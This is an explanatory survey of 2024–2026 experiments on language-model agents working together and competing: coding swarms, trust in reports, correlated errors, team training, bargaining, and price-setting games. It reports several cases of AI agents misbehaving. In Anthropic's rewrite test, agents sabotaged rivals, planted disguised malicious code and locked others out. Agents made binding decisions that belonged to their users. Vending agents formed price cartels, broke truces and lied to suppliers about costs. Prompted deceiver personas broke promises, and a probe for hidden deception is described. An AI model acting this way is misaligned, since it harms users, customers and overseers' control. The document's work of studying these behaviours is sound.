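The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

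Every swarm made a bad game, even when more of its work was merged. The controls were baffling and no human player could follow the pace. It made little difference whether the instructions left agents to organise themselves, gave them roles or put one in charge as chief executive. The measures show that newer models got in each other's way less, but a swarm can improve its merge rate just by dividing the work into separate pieces.

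### Whom to believe

Teammates also have to decide how far to rely on one another's information. In the first of two Anthropic tests of this, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener wasn't told that a source might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing which scout kept contradicting the others.

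As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the routing task fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a listener that knew which reports were false.

The second test required agents to believe facts that only one member reported. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that everyone held favoured the worse option, but individual members held private facts that together made the other one clearly better. The members talked and then voted. Over 400 rounds per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' mistakes came from how they shared or used the facts.

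Four voters tossing coins would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time. Most of the models' discussions were therefore about as good as chance or worse.

Making agents more sceptical of unsupported reports would help in the scout test and hurt in the group test. Suppose a listener scores evidence in points and multiplies the points from unsupported reports by a weight w. In the scout test, three points of well-supported evidence favour the north route and one scout's false report puts five points on the south route. The listener chooses correctly only if 5w is less than 3, which means w must be below 0.6. In the group test, three points of shared evidence favour the worse candidate and one member's true private fact puts five points on the better one. Here the listener chooses correctly only if w is above 0.6, so no single weight works for both tests.

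Agents can guard against lies and still listen to a lone member by trusting some sources more than others. This is possible in the scout test because the liar builds up a record of contradictions. But a member of a newly formed group has no record, and nobody else can confirm a fact that only one member knows. Anthropic points to human institutions that deal with this problem, such as reputation, or courts that give less weight to testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can get better at spotting lies without becoming more likely to ignore a lone member.

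Getting team members to share what they know is a separate problem from getting others to use it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) varied which members of a group held each fact while keeping the facts the same. A model making the group's decision gave more weight to a fact when a label showed that more members held it, which also happens in human groups. In free discussion, however, the main obstacle was getting the facts into the group's shared memory in the first place. In an experiment with people that the study cites, a language model acting as facilitator got participants to share more information, but their decisions did not improve.

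### Copies and shared mistakes

Most of these teams consist of copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch (a separate line of work) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

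Acting alike helps a team whose members must all make the same choice. Copies that all favoured the same lever would win the ten-lever game that strangers lose. But acting alike is harmful when the team needs to spread out. When Anthropic's agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

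Shared mistakes also weaken the case for asking several agents the same question. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation ρ, the group is worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten different models would be worth only about 2.2.

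Better models make fewer mistakes, but their copies may share a larger proportion of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model observe the same teammate and infer, for example, which convention it was following. With GPT-5.4-mini, a single observer was wrong 32% of the time and all three were wrong 16% of the time, compared with the 3.4% expected if their errors were independent. With Claude Opus 5.5, a single observer was wrong 11% of the time and all three were wrong 9% of the time, compared with an expected 0.15%. When one Opus 5.5 observer was wrong, the other two were therefore also wrong about four times in five, compared with half the time for GPT-5.4-mini.

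Whether shared errors harm a team depends on the task. Suppose two robots each misread a signal 20% of the time. If only one has to read it correctly, as with two lookouts, the team fails 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when their errors always coincide. If both have to be right, as when they lift a bar together, the team fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with shared ones. Beaumaster and Schrater confirmed that shared errors hurt in versions of Hanabi where one observer could make up for another's mistake. They had also predicted that shared errors would help in versions where a single mistake could end the game, but the two effects cancelled out there.

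Teams can mix different models to make their agents less alike, but agents can also grow more alike as they interact. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found correlated errors and converging preferences in teams where a central agent repeatedly broadcast updates to the others, and the remedies tested did not remove the problem. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practices, which might have prevented the flood of requests but could also spread a mistaken belief to every agent.

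### Training for teamwork

Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to the agents but gained little. They think developers will have to train models to collaborate, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). Standard training usually rewards a model for solving problems alone, but solo skill is a poor guide to a model's value in a team. In *Compositional RL* (2026), Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues measured that value as the drop in a team's score when they removed the model. They compared this drop with the model's solo score for five pools of models and three families of teamwork methods. The relationship was not significant in 12 of the 15 combinations and was weak in the other three.

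They then trained one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, inside a team with three larger models that did not change. Ideally, the reward for each attempt would be the team's score R minus b, the average score the team would get on that question without the learner. Working out b would mean running the team again without it. But the training method already compares each attempt j with the average of K attempts at the same question, so b cancels out:

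$$(R_j-b)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k-b)=R_j-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k .$$

When its teammates are fixed, a learner gets the same signal from a plain shared reward as from a reward for its own contribution. This only partly solves the credit problem, because a learner that speaks several times in one attempt gets the same reward for every contribution, helpful or not. If the teammates were also learning, the lazy-agent problem could return.

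Feng and colleagues tried this on eight tasks, from science questions to writing fast code for graphics chips, with three forms of teamwork, including debate. Training on the team's result raised the team's average score by 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the form of teamwork, and helped in all 24 combinations of task and teamwork. Training on solo results usually helped the team too, but sometimes lowered its score. In one case, the model's solo score on a multilingual test rose by 6.2 points while its team's score fell by 3.6.

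The difference was larger on olympiad questions that none of the models had trained on. Solo training lowered the team's score by 20 or 25 points, depending on the method, while team training raised it by 7.5. The trained model also helped under two forms of teamwork it had never practised. However, only one member received training, and a fixed procedure determined when it spoke and how the team combined the answers, whereas CooperBench agents have to work out such things for themselves.

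Other projects train particular roles. *CoRe-Code* (2026) trains a planner that writes instructions for other coding agents. The paper's measure of how much collaboration helps rose during training for all three base models. *CollabBench* (2026) trains a small model with simulated partners of varied personalities, which may make the model less dependent on any one partner's habits.

Training one agent to direct the others removes much of the need for agents to coordinate as equals. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2.5, which can create and direct up to 100 subagents. The training reward combined the quality of the result with two bonuses, one for working in parallel and one for finishing, and Moonshot reduced the weights of both bonuses during training. A bonus for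 parallel work alone could teach the model to start useless subagents, so Moonshot also used a measure that distinguishes real parallel progress from useless activity. The company has not published the full method, so it is hard for others to test how much of Kimi's performance comes from this training.

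## Experiments on talk, bargaining and collusion between language models with conflicting interests

Unlike the teammates in CooperBench, rivals can gain by breaking promises, exploiting a weak bargainer or fixing prices with other sellers. Language models have done all three in experiments. Some models do so more often than others, and whether they benefit depends on how the other agents can respond.

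### Talk in a noisy prisoner's dilemma

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, paired copies of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70%. In theory, grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs when that chance is at least 50%.

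The software also randomly flipped about one in ten of the 60 moves in a game, so an agent couldn't be sure that its partner had defected on purpose. In half the games, each agent wrote its partner one sentence per round after choosing its move, and the partner read it before the next round.

Each agent had one of three personas, which its partner couldn't see. Neutral agents had no special instructions. Benevolent agents were told to care about the partner's payoff as much as their own, without letting themselves be exploited. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and that they could consider misleading the partner. The researchers ran each pairing 15 times with messages and 15 times without.

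Messages helped neutral agents recover from mutual defection. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If those probabilities stay constant, the return takes about eleven rounds on average without messages and four or five with them. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then kept responding to each other's last move out of step, and both defected from round 20 until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and in the next round they did.

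Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next move, beyond what the latest moves already showed:

$$I(m_{t};\,a_{t+1}\mid \tilde a_{t}),$$

where m is the message, a the move the sender intends and ã the moves actually played. The maximum for a choice between two moves is one bit. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried 0.50 and 0.49 bits, and deceivers' messages carried 0.02. The deceivers promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and in 75% of those in which they cooperated, so a promise told the partner almost nothing. They broke 84% of these promises. Neutral agents broke 1.1%, although nothing in their instructions required honesty.

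Lying did not raise scores in this game. Deceivers averaged 1.63 points per round against benevolent partners, while pairs of benevolent agents averaged 1.90 and neutral pairs averaged 2.33. With one move in ten flipped, two agents that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89, and two that always tried to defect would average 1.29.

To see which persona would spread, the researchers simulated a population in which each persona grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Because they had few games, they repeated the calculation on 2,000 resampled payoff tables. Without messages, a population of deceivers could resist the other two personas in 26% of the tables. With messages, deceivers died out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70% of the tables.

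Other models may use communication less effectively. When Anthropic let Claude agents communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of lying inside the model. In rounds where a deceiver had promised cooperation, they compared its planned defections with cases where it had chosen to cooperate and the software flipped the move. A classifier using the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance at telling the two apart, while one using the network's internal activations separated them perfectly. This is weaker evidence of hidden intent than it sounds, because the researchers recorded the activations just as the agent was stating its move, so the classifier may have detected only which word was coming. Also, only 25 of the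 1,261 rounds were flipped attempts to cooperate.

### A deceiver in a shared orchard

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested four agents in a simplified river-cleaning game. Each round, an agent either harvested apples, which the harvesters split equally, or cleaned and got none. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two of the four had to clean to keep it steady. The apple yield began to fall once waste passed 15 units and reached zero at 100 units.

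Messages went to the whole group. The table gives average payoffs per round when one deceiver joined three other agents.

| Other agents | Messages | Deceiver | Each other agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

When agents could send messages, a deceiver among benevolent agents earned nearly twice as much, and the benevolent agents' payoff fell by a third. In 43% of the rounds in which deceivers harvested, they had pledged to clean. The other agents cleaned 71% to 78% of the time with messages, compared with 62% to 63% without them. The group therefore grew more apples, but the deceiver took all the extra apples and some that the others would otherwise have harvested.

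In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim can cut a deceiver's payoff from 5 to 1 by defecting on it. A cleaner can't withhold its work from the deceiver alone. If it stops cleaning, it leaves 4 more units of waste, which, when waste is above the threshold, reduces the whole group's apple yield by almost 5% of the full yield. Harvesting instead takes some apples away from the deceiver, but it makes the cleaner look like a second free rider to the remaining cleaners.

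Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that a public broadcast leaves no particular agent responsible for challenging a lie. Lack of information can't have been the main obstacle, since every prompt listed who had harvested and who had cleaned in earlier rounds. But the two games differ in several ways, including the number of players and whether messages are private. A more direct test of the explanation would be to let the cleaners shut one agent out of the harvest and keep everything else the same.

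Talk could also hurt groups with no deceiver. In two groups that mixed neutral and benevolent agents, talk lowered the total from 9.38 to 8.38 and from 9.19 to 8.67, because the agents cleaned too much and left apples unpicked.

All these results come from one small model, and prompts set the personas. The deceivers lied because their instructions invited them to, so the 84% doesn't measure how often a model would lie unprompted. "Benevolent" is also too strong a word for agents that meant to cooperate in only a third of their prisoner's dilemma moves, even with messages.

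Earlier work had found that discussion helped agents manage a shared resource. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues built in 2024, a group of agents repeatedly decided how much to take from a common stock, such as the fish in a lake, and then talked. Even the best models of the time sustained the stock in fewer than 54% of runs, but agents overused it more when the researchers removed the discussion. The GovSim agents had no instructions to deceive, which may be why talk helped there and did so much damage in the orchard.

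The Concordia contest, held the same year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested how well agents cooperated with unfamiliar partners in situations ranging from haggling to collective action. They fell well short of cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

### Haggling over a price

Buyers and sellers both gain from a deal but disagree about the price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations at Yale between five models from 2025. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 listings.

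The buyer had a secret maximum price b and the seller a secret minimum s. The seller posted a price, and the two then alternated for up to ten rounds. They could chat freely, but only a formal offer and acceptance made a deal, so the researchers never had to guess whether a price mentioned in conversation was a commitment. If they agreed on a price p, the buyer's share of the gains was

$$\frac{b-p}{b-s},$$

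and the seller got the rest. The table covers the 400 listings where a worthwhile deal existed. Shares are averages over completed deals, and the deal rates for DeepSeek-V3 follow from its other published scores.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
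| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

Sellers usually did better, probably because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller and closed nearly all its deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but still missed the most deals. When it bought from o3, it got only 12% of the gains.

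Overall, about 6% of worthwhile deals failed, compared with 44% in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, but the Yale listings were easier. For a typical second-hand item with past prices from $100 to $200, the seller's minimum was between $60 and $90 and the buyer's maximum between $40 and $210. A fixed price of $90 would be acceptable to every seller and complete 89% of worthwhile deals, missing only those with little to gain.

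The other 200 listings had no price that suited both sides, so the right outcome was to walk away. The models nearly always did, except when o3 was the buyer. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, although their instructions explicitly forbade it. On average, sellers sold at a loss 5% of the time against o3 and at most 0.4% of the time against any other buyer.

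A small difference in price can shift a larger share of the gains from a deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. If a seller would take $80 and a buyer would pay $100, raising a $90 price by 2% moves 9% of the $20 gain to the seller. A weak agent can also ignore its user's budget. One agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user hoped to spend $500.

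For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a contest at MIT in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents did better. This need not contradict the Yale result, in which the most accommodating buyer did worst, because Bergemann and colleagues measured how quickly an agent changed its price, and a friendly agent can still hold its price.

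In bargaining, an agent's instructions may matter less than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each sent a Claude agent to trade a book for them. Anthropic then reran these markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected an agent's bargaining results more than the instructions did.

It is hard to train a small model to bargain well. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but lowered the number of deals they closed. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in their share. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

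*PieArena* (2026) compared more than 25,000 negotiations between language models with 167 human sessions at a business school and placed the best models at the level of MBA students.

### Incompatible instructions

Agents can also come into conflict without any prices or scores, because their users want different things. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

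Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' work more aggressively over time. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's, and others locked their rivals out of the system.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents typically worked out that the others were following conflicting orders, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

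The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can take forceful action faster, whether or not it cooperates better. All three agents were also copies of the same model, which may have helped each guess what the others were trying to do. A mixture of models could take longer to make peace.

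In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to measure the program's performance in each language and choose the fastest version. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed this contest partly because it expected to win. In its private reasoning it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and it took care not to seem to be choosing a measure that favored it. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the work their users had asked for.

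The contest stopped the fight, but nobody asked the users whether speed should decide, and two of them lost under a rule that one of the competing agents had proposed. The agents had made a binding decision about something that belonged to their users. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites related work showing that a group of agents may resist human correction even if each member would accept it alone. In other runs, agents asked a human to decide, which keeps the choice with the people concerned as long as somebody answers.

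### Fixing prices without a word

When the agents are rival sellers, agreement between them can harm customers, who pay higher prices. The standard model is the Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set their prices and customers buy from the cheapest. In a single round, if one seller charges more than cost, a rival can charge slightly less and take the whole market, so competition drives the price down to cost.

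Anthropic placed three to eight agents in repeated versions of this game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication and left only a public board showing everyone's prices, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny.

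The theory of repeated games explains why silence needn't stop them. Let n sellers charge the same price p, with cost c and D customers per round. Each earns (p − c)D/n. A seller that undercuts the others by a tiny amount earns almost (p − c)D once, and nothing afterwards if they respond by selling at cost. If δ is the chance of another round, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ge 1-\frac1n .$$

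The threshold is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. This condition does not involve messages, but it does require the sellers to notice any undercut, and the public board shows them all undercuts.

Sellers also have to choose among many possible high prices, and talk would normally help them do so. They can use the board instead. One seller proposes a higher price by posting it, and the others accept by matching it. Copies of one model may not even need a proposal, because agents that independently choose the same name for a code branch could well choose the same price.

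However, identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because perfect competition would also produce them, at cost. To distinguish the two, we need to know how far the matched prices stayed above the wholesale price, and Anthropic's account doesn't include that figure for the silent version.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also saw sellers drift into keeping prices high without an explicit communication channel. Telling them not to collude was often not enough when collusion remained profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the ban. In the simulated auctions of *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyers and three sellers had an optional message channel, and every model tested used it to agree on minimum prices.

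Blocking private messages may still slow a cartel down or make it less precise. It also removes evidence, since an agreement reached through prices leaves no conversation for an investigator to read. Hiding rivals' prices would disrupt coordination through prices more directly, but customers need to see prices to compare them.

### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July version with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents could email one another under human names. They could also write to their "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might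 not act on it, but never acted.

According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a cartel in which nobody would sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, and matched the new price. Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

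The floor was so fragile because matching a price cut barely punishes the machine that made it. Suppose each machine sells q bottles a day at the agreed price and so earns 0.65q. A machine that undercuts by a cent and attracts everyone's customers earns 3 × 0.64q = 1.92q that day, a gain of 1.27q. If its rivals match the new price the next day, it earns only 0.01q a day less than under the cartel, so its gain would last more than four months. If all the machines then sold at cost for two days, the cheat would lose 1.30q, just enough to deter it, but the other machines would each lose as much.

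Agents could therefore collude without a channel for promises, and having one was not enough to make collusion last. Cartel members readily break their word when the penalty is small. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 identified price-fixing as something that could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

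The tendency to form cartels has risen and fallen from one Claude model to the next. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to propose price-fixing, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times over four games and rejected it every time.

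Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals, neither of which colluded, so it may have had fewer invitations to collude. But in its reasoning it often considered colluding and decided against it, which the difference in rivals alone can't explain.

Training is the most likely cause of these swings. Anderson says Anthropic traced the lying, cartels and threats in the Arena to two parts of Claude's training, one specific to business and the other meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. He says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left these out of Opus 4.8's training, but Andon Labs still found some cartels with that model, so the behaviour may only have declined. If Anthropic's explanation is right, training an agent to resist exploitation can also teach it to exploit others.

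Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 gave up cartels but still lied to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts. In another, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price.

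## Experiments on punishment, reputation, mediators and contracts among language models

Nobody enforced the price agreements between the rival vending machines. In other experiments, researchers have given language models ways to enforce cooperation, including tokens for punishing or rewarding one another, records of past behaviour, mediators, and contracts that software carries out. Capable models do well with mediators and contracts but often make poor use of punishment and reputation.

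### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of the public goods game from the earlier punishment calculation, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool. Each agent had another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on giving another member 1 token or taking 3 away. Agents saw an anonymised record of the last five rounds and couldn't talk to each other. The prompt didn't specify a goal.

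The design comes from an experiment with people, *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006). Most participants avoided the sanctioning group at first but had joined it by the end. The table compares them with some of the models.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
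| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, mostly chose the group without sanctions and contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. In one explanation, it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because nobody there could enforce cooperation.

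All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people punished more. A reward only moves a token between agents, whereas each token spent on punishment costs the group four. If agents contribute c tokens on average and spend p on punishment, their average payoff is

$$40 + 0.6c - 4p .$$

This explains why GPT-4o earned more than Llama although it contributed less. It also explains why o3-mini agents, which contributed almost as much as GPT-4o, ended up with fewer than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

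Changing behaviour through rewards takes more tokens than punishment does. Free riding gains an agent 15.4 tokens, so the others would have to give it at least 16 tokens every round for contributing. Deterring a free rider takes six punishment tokens, which the agents don't spend while everyone contributes. Agents can sustain generous rewards if each receives about as much as it gives, but an agent that accepts rewards and gives none ends up with more tokens than the others, which is again second-order free riding.

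Models also avoid punishing one another when they write the rules themselves. In 30 runs across three environments in *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt. They proposed many penalties, but the simulation or an overseer would impose all of them. No group proposed that members pay to punish one another.

### When punishment lowers contributions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo tested punishment without letting agents choose their group. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to each agent. In one version, agents could also pay 1 token to remove 3 from another agent.

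Teo takes the human benchmark from *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) and *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008). People's final-round contributions averaged 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. Across six sizes of Qwen, punishment lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's contributions, for example, fell from 15.6 to 13.6.

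One reason for the difference is that punishment had less room to raise contributions. People gradually stop contributing in the ordinary game, while the Qwen agents still gave between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round. But that doesn't explain why their contributions fell. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which made contributing even less worthwhile. The largest model (32 billion parameters) punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell slightly.

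Herrmann and colleagues had also found such "antisocial punishment" among people, with large differences between societies. One explanation is that free riders take revenge on the cooperators who punished them. This doesn't fit the models, because how much an agent punished others in one round hardly correlated with how much it had been punished in the round before. Two of the three models that targeted high contributors also did so in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

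Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" did not consistently change contributions, but it did change whom the agents targeted, so Teo regards the finding about high contributors as provisional. The software counted any reply it couldn't read as no punishment, so agents may have intended more punishment than the results show.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran nearly the same game on a wider range of open-weight models. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, in one case by more than half the endowment. Contributions fell more in models that spent more on punishment (a correlation of −0.84) and didn't change in the two that never punished. The correlation doesn't establish that punishment caused the falls, because falling contributions could also provoke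 punishment. But most of these models contributed more over time when they played without punishment, so it's unlikely that contributions would have fallen anyway.

### Punishment across generations

An older experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), gave agents ten generations to develop better strategies. In each generation, twelve agents running the same model played a donor game. In each encounter, one agent could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

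Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while GPT-4o became less so. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. Average donations began at 50% to 54% in those three runs and at 44% and 47% in the two that failed, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome.

Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. This raised Claude's final resources, lowered Gemini's and made little difference to GPT-4o's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.7% and Claude agents in 0.06%, which is four or five punishments in about 7,200 encounters over all the runs. The threat alone may have deterred Claude agents from being selfish, but the improvement could also be chance, because there were only five runs and their results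 varied widely.

### Four devices in one comparison

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, is the most useful experiment for choosing between repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts because it compared all four on the same models and games. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-30B. The prompts included an instruction for each model to maximise its own points and left out the games' familiar names.

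Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but either player could get 6 by naming 4 instead. By the same reasoning, 3 is the better reply to 4, and 2 is the better reply to 3, so rational players end up with 2 each.

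The fourth was a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, both get 10 points. If the first invests and the second keeps the returns, the first gets nothing and the second gets 20. If the first does not invest and the second does not choose to share, each gets 4.

Every model played three times against every combination of the others and against copies of itself. In the repetition and reputation versions, another round followed with probability 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. Mediators and contracts came from the proposal and voting stage described earlier, and players could still decline to use the winning proposal. The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when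 everyone cooperates.

| Device | Average over all pairings | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partners' own rounds only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Any of these devices can in theory support full cooperation, but in the experiments contracts recovered more than twice as much of the gain from cooperation as either form of reputation. It is less clear whether repetition or mediators worked better, because results varied widely between games. Without any device, the newer models almost always defected, but GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time.

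When models cooperated under these devices, they usually gave self-interested reasons. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning, and the most common reasons were maximising their own payoff and finding an equilibrium.

### What selection for higher payoffs does

The last column of the table comes from a calculation rather than further play. Tewolde and colleagues imagined a population in which users gradually switch to better-performing models. All six models start with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the share x of model k changes to

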